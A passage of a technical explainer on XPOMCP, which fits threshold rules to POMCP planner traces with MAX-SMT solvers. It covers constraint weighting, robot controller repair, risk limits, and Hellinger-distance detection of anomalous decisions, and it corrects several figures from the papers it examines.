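| 0.50 < x ≤ 0.85 | the open at 0.50, both listens at 0.85 | 3 |
| 0.85 < x ≤ 0.97 | the open at 0.50, the open at 0.85 | 2 |
| x > 0.97 | all four opens | 4 |

The first optimisation therefore puts x above 0.85 and no higher than 0.97, and the two broken clauses point to the two premature openings.

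A solver can find the best threshold without this table. As Mazzi describes, one part of the solver assigns true or false to each statement, and an arithmetic part checks whether the assignments are consistent. Suppose the solver starts by making every dummy false. The arithmetic part finds that x > 0.50 and x ≤ 0.50 conflict, and adds a clause that rules out this combination. So either a listen at 0.50 or the open at 0.50 must have its dummy set to true. The same kind of conflict arises between a listen and the open at 0.85. These two conflicts involve different steps, so every threshold breaks at least two clauses, and any threshold that breaks exactly two is optimal.

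The second optimisation picks the exact value of x. Any x above 0.85 and up to 0.97 violates the same two clauses, but only 0.97 matches a recorded belief, since the recorded belief 0.85 is just outside the range. The solver therefore returns "open exactly when p ≥ 0.97".

This result depends on a majority at 0.85, where the agent listened twice and opened once. With one more opening there, thresholds of 0.85 and 0.97 would both break three clauses. With two more, 0.85 would still break three but 0.97 would break four, so the solver would choose 0.85. It would then treat the premature openings at 0.85 as expected behaviour and report the two listens as violations. MAX-SMT copes well with occasional mistakes, but if a policy makes the same mistake more often than not, the solver will fit the rule to the mistake unless a hard constraint prevents it.

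### Choosing among equally good thresholds

The order of the two optimisations matters. If the solver looked for the nearest recorded belief first, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97 would all be perfect choices, whatever the actions were. When it minimises broken clauses first, the second optimisation can only break ties. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, a 2021 paper on the same algorithm, notes that this second step maximises a real-valued function instead of counting clauses. Some solvers have this kind of ordering built in. *OPTIMATHSAT*, by Sebastiani and Trentin, presents one that can handle several objectives lexicographically, so that each later objective only decides between solutions that are equally good on the earlier ones. XPOMCP uses the solver Z3, and a later version of the algorithm in Mazzi's thesis achieves the same ordering by making the minimum number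 of broken clauses a hard constraint before the second optimisation starts.

Choosing the nearest recorded belief is a convention, and other choices would be reasonable. Mazzi calls the result the strict rule, because it covers only beliefs at which the agent has been seen to take the action. The loose rule extends as far beyond those beliefs as it can without breaking more clauses. In the toy trace, the strict threshold is 0.97 and the loose one is just above 0.85. The trace fits both equally well, so it leaves the threshold undetermined over a range of about 0.12. XPOMCP normally returns only the strict rule, so a reader who sees 0.97 can't tell that 0.86 would have fitted equally well.

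One way to narrow the range is to collect decisions inside it. Mazzi's extension, Active XPOMCP, starts with about five ordinary runs and fits both rules. It then starts a new run in which POMCP chooses its actions as usual. If some possible observation would lead to a belief that satisfies the loose rule but not the strict one, the program gives POMCP that observation, even if it is unlikely. POMCP then has to make a decision at a belief that the trace did not cover. The program adds the new run to the trace, fits both rules again, and repeats the process until their thresholds are nearly equal.

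In rocksample, the unknown is how confident the robot must be before it samples a rock. After 15 runs, the range for this threshold was 0.098 narrower on average with steered runs than with ordinary runs. The advantage then shrank, because ordinary runs eventually reach the informative beliefs too. Steered runs contain more unlikely observations than the robot would meet in practice, so the number of violations in them doesn't measure how often the robot would misbehave. Because the solver counts steps, steered runs can also change which behaviour is in the majority.

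### The fitted rule for Tiger

The full Tiger template has a rule for listening and one for each door, with the same thresholds for both doors. A further hard constraint requires the opening threshold to be above 0.9. Mazzi and colleagues fitted it to a trace from a badly misconfigured POMCP, with the constant c at 40 instead of 110. In traces with this setting, about 24% of the decisions were wrong. The solver returned:

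- listen exactly when the belief in each door is at most 0.847
- open a door exactly when the belief in it is at least 0.966

This is a sensible summary of how to play Tiger, extracted from a planner that often played it badly. (The main text of the 2021 paper gives the two thresholds as 0.8638 and 0.9644 when it discusses them. The rule itself, the supplement and the 2023 paper all have 0.847 and 0.966.)

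The obvious oddity is the gap between the thresholds. According to Mazzi and colleagues, it exists because the trace contains no beliefs there, so XPOMCP cannot build a rule for them. That makes it sound as though a longer trace might fill the gap, but the arithmetic of Tiger nearly rules this out. Each sound changes the odds on a door by a factor of 17/3, so turning the thresholds back into leads (the number of sounds by which a door is ahead) gives

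ln(0.847/0.153) / ln(17/3) ≈ 0.99 and ln(0.966/0.034) / ln(17/3) ≈ 1.93

The gap therefore covers leads between 0.99 and 1.93 sounds. A lead has to be a whole number, and the only one in that range is 1, just above the lower edge. A lead of 1 gives an exact belief of 0.85, and a lead of 2 gives 0.970. A million more runs would add more points close to these two values, scattered slightly by particle noise, but almost none between them.

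The gap between the thresholds isn't strictly empty. The supplement to the 2021 paper lists two steps there, one where the agent listened at 0.8471 and one where it opened a door at 0.860. Both values are noisy versions of 0.85. The part of the gap that is empty starts a little higher.

Finding out what POMCP does in that stretch depends on changing its starting belief. An agent that starts with a belief of 0.6 in the right door and hears one favourable sound reaches odds of 1.5 × 17/3 = 8.5, or a belief of about 0.895. Active XPOMCP wouldn't help, because it only looks for beliefs that POMCP can reach from its usual start. Mazzi reports that the active method has no advantage over the passive one on Tiger and attributes this to the problem being too easy. The spacing of the beliefs offers a more specific reason, since there are hardly any between the clusters for the active method to find.

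#### Why the listening threshold is 0.847

The solver placed the gap's lower edge, the listening threshold, near the bottom of the cluster of beliefs around 0.85. This is surprising because a good Tiger policy listens at 0.85, so one would expect the threshold to be just above the cluster.

Of the 2,659 steps in the trace, 1,601 satisfy the rule and 1,058 do not. Mazzi and colleagues classify 637 of the 1,058 as far from the rule, which leaves 421 close to it. These 421 must be listening steps like the one at 0.8471, because opening a door at a belief near 0.85 is far from the opening threshold. Raising the listening threshold above the cluster would have satisfied 421 more clauses, but it would also have broken one clause for every door the agent opened at the same beliefs, since the listening rule forbids opening where it requires listening. The solver minimises broken clauses and did not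 raise the threshold, so the agent must have opened a door at those beliefs at least 421 times.

So at 0.85, this planner opened a door at least as often as it listened, as in the toy trace when the mistake is at least as common as the correct decision. By the same count, an opening threshold near 0.85 would have fitted the trace at least as well as 0.966. Only the expert's hard constraint that the threshold be above 0.9 ruled it out, which kept the rule from allowing the planner's most common mistake. The trace then determined the exact value within that constraint.

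The exact value 0.847 is not very reliable. At beliefs near 0.85, the planner sometimes listens and sometimes opens, so no single threshold can fit all of its decisions there. The exact threshold the solver picks within this cluster depends on which noisy beliefs happened to go with which action.

#### Beliefs at which the rule allows nothing

The template contains three separate "exactly when" rules, and they don't have to cover every belief. At a belief of 0.90, the first rule forbids listening because 0.90 is above 0.847. The other two forbid opening either door because 0.90 and 0.10 are both below 0.966. There are no other actions, so an agent at 0.90 would break one of the rules whatever it did.

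This is harmless when the rule only has to describe a trace, since ordinary Tiger runs don't reach a belief of 0.90. In a problem with more varied beliefs, the gap could produce violations that are uninformative about the policy. An expert can close it by adding another hard constraint that makes the listening and opening thresholds equal. The rule would then cover every belief, but the point at which it switches from listening to opening would still be largely arbitrary.

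The three rules also affect how heavily a mistake is penalized. With the fitted thresholds, an agent that opens a door at 0.50 breaks two clauses, one because it should have listened and one because it should not have opened. An agent that opens at 0.860 breaks only the clause for opening, since 0.860 is already outside the listening range. Each dummy has a penalty of 1, so the first mistake is penalized twice as much as the second. Here that happens to match how bad the mistakes are, but it is an unintended side effect of having a rule for each action.

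### How far a fitted rule reaches

A fitted rule summarises the decisions in one trace, in a form that the expert chose and within limits that the expert set. How much it depends on the trace becomes clear when one fits the same template to different amounts of data. Mazzi and colleagues did this for velocity regulation, with the constant c at 90 instead of 103 for the larger trace. The template was the one with a third alternative for fast driving:

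fast ⇔ (p₀ ≥ x₁ or p₂ ≤ x₂ or (p₀ ≥ x₃ and p₁ ≥ x₄)), where x₁ ≥ 0.9

| | 350 steps | 3,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| x₂ | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| x₃ | 0.714 | 0.838 |
| x₄ | 0.113 | 0.132 |
| Steps that break the rule | 3 | 33 |

The smaller trace appears to be part of the larger one, since the beliefs in two of its three violations also occur among the 33. The share of violations is about the same, just under 1%, so the fit looks equally good in both columns. But x₃ differs by more than 0.12. The rule fitted to the smaller trace allows the robot to drive fast when it is 72% sure that the segment is clear, provided that the probability of light obstruction is at least 11.3%. The rule fitted to the larger trace, which has ten times the data, does not allow this. The fit to the smaller trace also gives exactly 0.900 for x₁, the lowest value the expert allowed, so this value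 probably reflects the expert's limit more than anything the robot did.

Even the larger trace may not determine x₃ and x₄. In their 2023 paper, Mazzi and colleagues fitted a template without the third alternative to the same 3,500 steps. They obtained p₀ ≥ 0.910 or p₂ ≤ 0.011, and again 33 steps broke the rule. If both counts are right, the third alternative explained no additional steps. The solver could have disabled it by setting x₃ and x₄ to 1 without changing the number of broken clauses. The values 0.838 and 0.132 therefore can't be taken as facts about the robot. A quick check is to remove an alternative, refit the rule and see whether the number of violations goes up.

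A fitted rule also covers beliefs that no trace contains. The Tiger rule requires the agent to open a door at 0.995, a belief that a good policy never reaches, and to listen at 0.70, which doesn't occur in ordinary play either. Both requirements come from the template, which assumes that there is one threshold and that the agent behaves the same way everywhere above it. This assumption is surely right for Tiger, because the case for opening a door only gets stronger as the belief rises. It is less safe for a robot on a cluttered path, because the template uses only the belief about the current segment. Two beliefs that agree about this segment are treated as the same, even if one robot expects a clear path ahead and the other expects obstacles all the way.

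Mazzi makes a similar distinction in the thesis. Ordinary XPOMCP produces rules that describe a set of executions, while the active version is meant to describe the policy itself. The active version comes closer to this, but it too learns only from decisions that POMCP has made. When the strict and loose thresholds meet, we know from the trace where the threshold lies, assuming that a threshold is the right description. POMCP may still violate it next time, since the planner runs new random simulations at every step. A trace of only 3,500 decisions could contain no violations of the rule even if the planner makes a dangerous choice once in every 100,000 decisions.

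## Hard constraints, soft constraints and weights

The solver satisfies all the hard constraints and minimises the total weight of the soft ones it breaks. The expert's choice of which constraints to make hard, and the weights on the soft ones, can therefore change a fitted rule as much as the trace does. For example, the misconfigured Tiger planner opened doors at a belief of 0.85 at least as often as it listened there, and only a hard constraint kept that behaviour out of the fitted rule.

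### What belongs on each side

Some constraints are hard because the rule would make no sense without them. For example, a probability threshold must lie between 0 and 1, whatever the trace contains.

Other constraints describe structure that the expert is sure of. The Tiger template uses the same thresholds for both doors. In the battery problem, Mazzi and colleagues use one threshold u for every distance to the next recharge station, so that the risk the rule accepts doesn't depend on the distance. Such constraints also pool the evidence, since a decision about the left door helps determine the threshold for the right one. If the expert is wrong about the symmetry, for example because the agent hears worse on one side, the difference won't appear in the fitted rule. Fitting the rule with and without the equality would reveal it.

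Safety limits are hard constraints because the expert wants them to hold even if the trace contradicts them, which it may well do. Agreement with the recorded steps has to be a soft constraint, because a noisy planner makes inconsistent decisions and no threshold can match them all.

When a safety limit determines the fitted threshold, the threshold reflects the expert's choice more than the planner's behavior. In rocksample, for example, the robot should sample a rock only if its belief that the rock is valuable is at least u, with u ≥ 0.8 as a hard constraint. Mazzi and colleagues fitted u to planners with different numbers of particles. With 2^16 particles or more, u was between 0.818 and 0.835. With 2^15 or fewer, it was always 0.800 or 0.801 because the limit kept it from going lower. Finding out how much confidence these planners required would mean removing the limit and fitting the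 rule again.

The battery template has no such limit, but its fitted u stayed between 0.9897 and 0.9899 across three settings of the constant c, including one at which the battery ran out in 11 of 100 runs. Sensible decisions were presumably common enough in those traces to determine the threshold without a limit.

### Equal weights that do not count equally

XPOMCP gives every clause a weight of 1, but opening a Tiger door at 0.50 breaks two of the fitted rules and opening one at 0.86 breaks only one. Those two penalties happen to match how bad the mistakes are. The match breaks down once listening is included:

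| Decision | Rules it breaks | Penalty | Expected reward of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| open at 0.50 | listen and open | 2 | −45 |
| open at 0.86 | open | 1 | −5.4 |
| listen at 0.90 | listen | 1 | −1 |
| listen at 0.97 | listen and open | 2 | −1 |

Listening once more than necessary at 0.97 does almost no harm, but the solver penalizes it as much as a blind opening at 0.50 and twice as much as a premature opening at 0.86. Sharing a single dummy literal per step among all the rules makes every decision count once, but it still penalizes a harmless delay as much as a reckless opening.

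The trace also weights beliefs by frequency, so a belief that occurs 500 times has 500 times the influence of one that occurs once. Every Tiger run starts at a belief of 0.50, so in a trace of 1,000 runs and 2,659 steps, more than a third of the steps are at that belief. An expert who cares most about rare situations has to collect more decisions from those situations or give the existing ones larger weights.

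### Putting a weight on the important action

Larger weights can backfire, as the toy trace from the previous section shows. It has two listens and one opening at 0.50, the same again at 0.85, and two openings at 0.97. Suppose an engineer decides that opening a door is the action that matters, and gives each recorded opening a weight of w while each listen keeps a weight of 1. For the rule "open exactly when p ≥ x", the total penalties are:

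| Threshold | Penalty | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.50 < x ≤ 0.85 | w + 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.85 < x ≤ 0.97 | 2w | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x > 0.97 | 4w | 4 | 8 | 12 |

When w is below 2, the solver returns a threshold of 0.97. At exactly 2, three thresholds tie. Above 2, the best threshold drops to 0.50 or lower, and since the belief in the likelier door is never below 0.50, the rule becomes "always open". No value of w makes 0.85 the only best choice.

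The engineer wanted to emphasise the dangerous action, but the resulting rule recommends it everywhere. The weight on a recorded step sets how much priority the solver gives to reproducing that step, and the two premature openings are the steps the engineer least wants reproduced.

Adding the hard constraint x ≥ 0.9 fixes the rule. The only possible penalties are then 2w and 4w, so the solver chooses 0.97 for every positive w. With w = 3, the constraint raises the lowest possible penalty from 4 to 6. Comparing the lowest penalties with and without a hard constraint is a quick way to check whether it is overriding the trace.

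The engineer can also base the weights on the rewards. If the agent has one move left, opening instead of listening loses 44 points of expected reward at 0.50, loses 5.5 at 0.85, and gains 7.7 at 0.97. If the engineer gives the two bad openings weights of 44 and 5.5 and everything else a weight of 1, the solver returns "always open", with a penalty of 4 against at least 46 for any other rule. If every step instead gets the number for its belief, whichever action the agent took, the penalties for the four threshold ranges, from lowest to highest, are 99, 55, 49.5 and 64.9. The solver then returns 0.97 again. The margin is small, but weights that depend on the situation at least don't favour one action over the other.

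### Weighted sums and strict priority

In a weighted sum, enough small violations can outweigh a large one. Strict priority prevents this, because each later objective only chooses among solutions that tie on the earlier ones. If the listens in the toy trace have priority, x has to be above 0.85, and the openings then determine its value, 0.97. If the openings have priority, the result is "always open", the same as with any w above 2.

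For a given trace, a soft constraint whose weight exceeds the total of all the others has strict priority over them, and behaves like a hard constraint provided that it can be satisfied. A much smaller weight is often enough. Suppose the limit x ≥ 0.9 is soft, with weight W, and openings have a weight of 3. The violated constraints have a total weight of 6 if the limit is obeyed and 4 + W if it is ignored, so the solver obeys the limit for any W above 2, even though the other weights add up to 16.

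A soft constraint with a large weight is therefore a poor substitute for a hard one. If every step of the toy trace occurred 1,000 times, W would have to exceed 2,000. An engineer who tested a weight of 100 on a short trace would see the limit hold, but the limit would then fail on a longer trace from the same planner.

Hard constraints also make experts' mistakes easier to notice. If an expert writes both x ≥ 0.9 and x ≤ 0.8, a solver that treats them as hard returns "unsatisfiable", and someone has to find the error. If both are soft with very large weights, the solver violates one and returns a rule that looks normal.

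Z3, the solver XPOMCP uses, can combine weighted sums with strict priority. A user can give each soft constraint a weight and a group name, and Z3 adds up the weights in each group to form a separate objective. By default it optimises these objectives in strict priority, in the order the user declared them, which suits XPOMCP's two optimisations. Z3 can also optimise each objective on its own, or list the solutions in which no objective can improve without making another worse. OptiMathSAT, the solver by Sebastiani and Trentin, has similar options and can also minimise the worst of several objectives.

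Strict priority works well for counts, because they often tie. It works badly when the top objective is a continuous quantity such as risk, because ties are then rare and the lower objectives hardly ever matter. If the velocity-regulation robot minimised its collision risk first and its travel time second, it would drive at its slowest speed along the whole path. Mazzi and colleagues point out that this is the only strategy that guarantees no collisions, but that it is a poor one. A hard limit on the risk, with free choice below it, avoids this problem.

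Rankings are attractive when people can agree on what matters more but not on how much more. Rulebooks, a format proposed for self-driving cars, rank rules this way. For example, avoiding a pedestrian might rank above staying in the lane, and staying in the lane above a smooth ride. Designers can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other.

Weights can also be inferred from examples. If an expert prefers a threshold of 0.97 to one of 0.50 for the toy trace, that preference implies 2w < 4. Fixing the threshold determines which clauses break, so each such comparison gives a linear inequality in the weights. An SMT solver can then search for weights that satisfy all the inequalities, or show that none exist. A few comparisons still leave a wide range of possible weights; for example, this one allows any w below 2.

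### Repairing a robot controller

XPOMCP derives its soft constraints from the robot's decisions and does not change the robot. In *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT*, Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2018) instead use an engineer's corrections as soft constraints, and the solver changes the robot's controller to satisfy them.

The robot's controller is a state machine. Each state runs one behaviour, such as going to the ball, intercepting it or kicking it, and a transition function determines when to switch. This function depends on parameters, such as the greatest distance at which the robot should try to kick, and values that work in simulation often fail on a real carpet. After a run, the engineer marks a few moments in the log when the robot was in the wrong state, along with the state it should have been in. The engineer doesn't have to know which parameter caused the error.

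For each correction, the method takes the transition code and fills in the sensor readings from that moment, so that only the parameters remain unknown. In one example, a soccer robot kept moving towards the ball when it should have kicked. With the readings filled in, the condition for kicking is

π/60 < aimMargin and 50 < maxDist and 40 < 0.5 · maxDist and 5 > 2 + kickTimeout

The current values are π/50 for aimMargin, 80 for maxDist and 2 for kickTimeout. Only the third comparison fails, because half of 80 is exactly 40. Filling in the readings also removes most of the sines and cosines, which the solver can't handle. If a parameter appears inside a sine, the method leaves it at its current value. The 0.5 in the formula comes from such a parameter, a viewing angle of 30 degrees.

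The solver then looks for a change δⱼ to each remaining parameter that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ + Σⱼ |δⱼ|

where wᵢ is 0 if the new parameters satisfy correction i and a fixed penalty H if they don't. In the example, Holtz and colleagues report that the solver raises maxDist from 80 to 80.5. (By the printed formula any increase would do, however small, so there is strictly speaking no smallest repair.)

H is the penalty for each correction the solver leaves unsatisfied. If a correction requires maxDist to go above 85, a change of just over 5, the solver would leave the parameter alone with H = 1 and change it with H = 10. If H is larger than any total change the parameters' physical limits permit, satisfying corrections takes strict priority over keeping the changes small. However, engineers sometimes give mistaken or contradictory corrections, and with a very large H the solver would move the parameters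 as far as necessary to satisfy a mistaken one.

The printed objective also adds up changes in different units. A change of 1 in maxDist is just over 1% of its value, but a change of 1 in aimMargin, an angle in radians, is about 57 degrees. Both add the same amount to the objective, so when either change would satisfy a correction, the solver tends to choose the one that is a smaller number in its own unit. Dividing each change by the parameter's plausible range would remove this dependence on units.

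The repairs worked well in tests. For three simulated controllers, Holtz and colleagues compared the starting parameters, the parameters a domain expert found in 30 minutes with full access to the code, and the parameters the solver found from two or three corrections:

| Controller | Corrections | Success before | Success, expert | Success, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soccer attacker | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
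| soccer deflector | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| docking with a charger | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Success is measured by goals scored, balls deflected and dockings completed in thousands of new scenarios, so the results show more than whether the solver satisfied the corrections it was given. The comparison with the expert is weaker evidence because it is based on half an hour's work. The comparison with an exhaustive search over six of the attacker's parameters is more informative. That search also reached 89%, but it took 1,300 hours of computing time, while the solver took 10 milliseconds.

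The attacker's success rate depends on which moments the engineer corrects. In another test, the team drew random subsets from a pool of 40 corrections. Some single corrections raised the success rate sharply, while others did almost nothing. The average success rate peaked at 87% with 23 corrections, slightly below what two corrections achieved in the table.

On a real robot, the attacker succeeded in about 25% of 90 trials with the parameters from simulation. Three corrections raised this to 73%, and two more raised it to about 85%. A more complicated attacker that the group had tuned for RoboCup 2017 succeeded in about 75% of the same trials. However, it had extra states for special cases that the trials didn't include, so the simpler attacker is not necessarily the better player.

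In a later version, *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair*, Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2020) added controllers for autonomous driving and tested how the choice of solver and the optimisation settings affect the repairs. They report that a few corrections are still enough and that the repaired controllers don't overcorrect.

### A 5% risk limit that covers one belief

A hard constraint enforces only the condition it encodes. The velocity-regulation template in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* puts a hard limit of 0.9 on x₁, the required belief that the segment is clear. But the template joins this belief condition to alternatives with "or", so the robot can drive fast without meeting it.

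In their 2023 paper, Mazzi and colleagues limited the risk of a collision instead. For a robot that drives fast, they compute the risk from its belief as

risk(p₀, p₁, p₂) = 0.028p₀ + 0.11p₁ + 0.25p₂

and the template becomes

fast ⇔ (p₀ ≥ x₁ or p₂ ≤ x₂), where risk(x₁, 1 − x₁ − x₂, x₂) < 0.05

They present this as a guarantee that every decision respects the 5% limit. The solver returned p₀ ≥ 0.910 or p₂ ≤ 0.011, and they give the worst-case risk as 3.3%.

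Their worst case is the belief (0.910, 0.079, 0.011), which only just meets both conditions. It would be a reasonable candidate if the rule required both, but the rule requires only one. A robot that assigns 98.9% probability to light obstruction, 1.1% to heavy obstruction and none to a clear segment satisfies p₂ ≤ 0.011, so the rule requires it to drive fast. By the printed formula, its risk is 0.11 × 0.989 + 0.25 × 0.011, or 11.2%, more than twice the limit.

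A short query would have caught this. It asks for any belief that the rule admits and whose risk is 5% or more. In SMT-LIB, which puts each operator before its arguments, it reads:

```
(declare-const p0 Real)
(declare-const p1 Real)
(declare-const p2 Real)
(assert (and (>= p0 0) (>= p1 0) (>= p2 0)))
(assert (= (+ p0 p1 p2) 1))
(assert (or (>= p0 0.910) (<= p2 0.011)))
(assert (>= (+ (* 0.028 p0) (* 0.11 p1) (* 0.25 p2)) 0.05))
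(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The answer is "satisfiable", and (0, 0.989, 0.011) is one belief the solver could return. Without the condition on p₂, the answer would be "unsatisfiable", because the riskiest belief with p₀ ≥ 0.910 is (0.910, 0, 0.090), with a risk of 4.8%.

Mazzi and colleagues fitted the same template to planners with four settings of the constant c. In the table below, the thresholds and reported risk are theirs, and the last three columns are recalculated from the printed formula.

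| c | x₁ | x₂ | Reported risk | Risk at (x₁, 1 − x₁ − x₂, x₂) | Highest risk with p₀ ≥ x₁ | Highest risk with p₂ ≤ x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0.911 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| 90 | 0.910 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.048 | 0.112 |
| 70 | 0.898 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.114 |
| 50 | 0.828 | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.066 | 0.120 |

The reported risks don't follow from the printed coefficients, which also appear in the collision table in Mazzi's thesis. With these coefficients, the thresholds in the bottom row break the 5% limit even at the single belief where the template imposes it, so the solver should have rejected them. Either the experiments used slightly different numbers or the reported column is wrong. The reported risks differ from those the coefficients give by at most about 0.006, which is too little to account for risks of 11% or 12%.

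For c = 90, the limit probably had no effect on the fit, since Mazzi and colleagues got almost the same thresholds from the same trace in 2021 without a risk limit. For c = 50, where the planner failed in 31 of 100 runs, the new limit allowed a threshold of 0.828, which the old limit of 0.9 would have ruled out.

Extending the limit to every belief takes little extra work because the risk is a linear function of the belief, so the riskiest belief that a condition admits always lies at a corner of the region. For p₀ ≥ x₁ that corner is (x₁, 0, 1 − x₁), and its risk is below 5% if x₁ is above 0.901, just above the experts' original limit of 0.9. For p₂ ≤ x₂ the corner is (0, 1 − x₂, x₂), and its risk is 0.11 + 0.14x₂, which is at least 11% for every x₂, so no threshold works. If the hard constraint covered every belief, the solver would return "unsatisfiable", and the expert would learn that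 the template can't meet the limit.

One way to fix the template is to put the risk into the rule directly:

fast ⇔ risk(p₀, p₁, p₂) ≤ u, where u < 0.05

The risk at each recorded step is a known number, so the solver only has to find u, and a limit on u covers every belief. The hard constraint in Tiger works for the same reason, because the belief in a door determines the risk of opening it. The new rule would also be less arbitrary than the fitted rule, which forbids driving fast at the belief (0.853, 0.126, 0.021), where the risk is 4.3%, but requires it where the risk is 11.2%. One of the recorded fast moves that break the fitted rule was made at that 4.3% risk.

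There is no sign that the robot ever reached a belief like (0, 0.989, 0.011), and its poor sensor makes such beliefs unlikely. A sensor that could distinguish light obstruction from heavy would produce them routinely, and a filter built from the fitted rule would let the robot drive fast in all of them.

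## Separating unexpected decisions from approximation error

A fitted rule only approximates a policy, so some reasonable decisions break it. In the velocity-regulation trace, one of the fast moves broke the rule even though its collision risk was just 4.3%. Mazzi and colleagues attribute such violations to approximation, since a few thresholds can't reproduce everything a planner does, and expect them to lie close to the rule's boundary. They expect bugs, and decisions that depended on something outside the template, to lie further away. XPOMCP therefore measures how far each violation is from the rule and counts only the distant ones as unexpected decisions.

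### Measuring the distance

The procedure needs the fitted rule, the steps that break it and a threshold τ between 0 and 1:

1. Draw beliefs at random and keep those that satisfy the rule, until there are 1,000 of them.
2. For each step that breaks the rule, compute the distance from its belief to each of the 1,000 and keep the smallest.
3. Report the step as unexpected if this smallest distance is at least τ.

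The distance between two beliefs P and Q is the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)² )

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs with no possible state in common. Multiplying out the square in its definition gives a form that is easier to compute by hand, H = √(1 − Σᵢ √(PᵢQᵢ)).

The papers label this quantity H², but the formula has an outer square root, so it is H. Anyone who reimplements the test from the label will get different results. With τ = 0.1, H flags four steps in the main velocity-regulation trace, while H² would flag one.

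The square roots make the distance sensitive to small probabilities. Moving one percentage point of belief onto a state that had none gives a distance of 0.071, while moving one point between two equally likely states gives 0.007. This suits a rule such as "drive fast if heavy obstruction is at most 1.3% likely", where a few points matter a lot. The Tiger rule requires a belief of 0.966 to open a door. With τ = 0.1, an opening that breaks this rule counts as approximation error if the belief is above about 0.90. With τ = 0.045, the belief must be above about 0.94.

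As printed, the procedure catches only actions taken when their rule's condition does not hold. Suppose the robot drives slowly through a segment that it believes is clear with probability 0.95. This breaks an "exactly when" rule for driving fast, but the belief satisfies the rule's condition, so the distance to the nearest satisfying belief is close to zero. The test would therefore not flag the sensible slow moves in the very short subsegment from Mazzi's worked example, but it would also not flag a robot that never drives fast. Tiger avoids this problem because listening has its own rule, and the test can measure an unnecessary listen against it.

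### The same decision under two fitted rules

In one run of velocity regulation, the robot drove fast when its belief was (0.335, 0.331, 0.334), which assigns almost equal probabilities to the segment being clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. Mazzi and colleagues reported a distance of 0.35 for this belief under the rule they fitted to 3,500 steps, and 0.27 under the rule from a 350-step trace.

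The difference comes from the third alternative in the template. In the smaller trace's rule, this alternative allows fast driving when p₀ is at least 0.714 and p₁ at least 0.113, so it admits the belief (0.714, 0.143, 0.143). For that belief,

Σᵢ √(PᵢQᵢ) = √(0.335 · 0.714) + √(0.331 · 0.143) + √(0.334 · 0.143) = 0.4891 + 0.2176 + 0.2185 = 0.9252

and H = √(1 − 0.9252) = 0.27. The larger trace's rule requires p₀ to be at least 0.838 in the third alternative, which excludes this belief. The nearest belief that it does admit is about (0.496, 0.491, 0.013), at a distance of 0.351. The published figure is 0.3526, slightly higher because 1,000 random beliefs don't include the exact nearest one.

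The nearest belief that satisfies the rule is an odd reference point, because the printed collision table gives it a 7.1% chance of a crash at full speed and it satisfies the rule only through the alternative p₂ ≤ 0.013. The distance of 0.35 therefore measures how far a reckless decision is from one that is only slightly less reckless.

For this belief, the choice of rule makes no practical difference because both distances are well above 0.1. But another fast move, at (0.678, 0.228, 0.094), has a distance of 0.139 under the rule from the larger trace and 0.029 under the other, so only the first rule flags it. The robot's belief and action are the same in both cases, so a distance means little without the fitted rule that produced it.

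### Tiger, where the right answers are known

Tiger is small enough to compute an exact optimal policy, which gives the correct action at every step. Mazzi and colleagues introduced errors by setting POMCP's search constant c below its proper value of 110. They generated 50 traces of 1,000 runs for each of four settings. At 110, the planner made no errors to detect.

The baseline for XPOMCP was isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that cuts the data at random and treats a point as anomalous if only a few cuts separate it from the rest. Isolation forest received the belief and action of each step, but no template.

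AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong decision above a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the method flags. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, while F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold, and both have a maximum of 1.

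| c | Wrong decisions | AUC, XPOMCP / forest | Average precision, XPOMCP / forest | F1, XPOMCP / forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.993 / 0.964 | 0.986 / 0.057 | 0.979 / 0.020 |
| 65 | 2.03% | 0.999 / 0.992 | 0.999 / 0.539 | 0.999 / 0.771 |
| 40 | 23.74% | 0.995 / 0.675 | 0.987 / 0.333 | 0.980 / 0.437 |

(The papers head the second column "% errors" but print fractions, such as 0.2374.)

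XPOMCP outperforms isolation forest in every comparison. The bottom row shows the largest improvement in AUC, the 47% cited in the abstract of the 2021 paper. However, that row is a poor test of isolation forest, because the algorithm relies on anomalies being rare and nearly a quarter of the decisions there are wrong.

The top row is unfair for a different reason. A run of Tiger under the optimal policy takes about 3.7 steps on average, so a trace with c = 85 has roughly 3,700 steps and only one or two errors. Isolation forest requires a setting for the share of the data to flag, and Mazzi and colleagues tried 100 values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The smallest useful value is therefore about 0.005, which flags some 18 steps. Even a perfect ranking would then have a precision of about 0.08, so the forest's average precision of 0.057 is not far from the best possible on that grid. The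 middle row is the fairest comparison. In that row, the two methods have almost the same AUC, but XPOMCP has a clearly higher F1.

Mazzi and colleagues chose τ by fitting rules to 5 traces, trying 100 thresholds on the other 45, and keeping the one with the best F1. The reported F1 comes from those same 45 traces, so it is slightly optimistic. They tuned isolation forest in the same way. The choice of τ hardly matters for Tiger, because the violations fall into separate clusters by distance. In the trace with 1,058 violations, the distances are close to 0, around 0.15 or around 0.4. Listening at a belief of 0.8471, just above the fitted listening threshold, has a distance close to 0. Opening a door at 0.85 has a distance of 0.15, and opening one at 0.50 has a distance of 0.42. Any τ between roughly 0.02 and 0.13 should therefore flag the same steps. With τ = 0.045, XPOMCP flagged 637 steps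 in this trace, which were exactly the steps where the decision was wrong.

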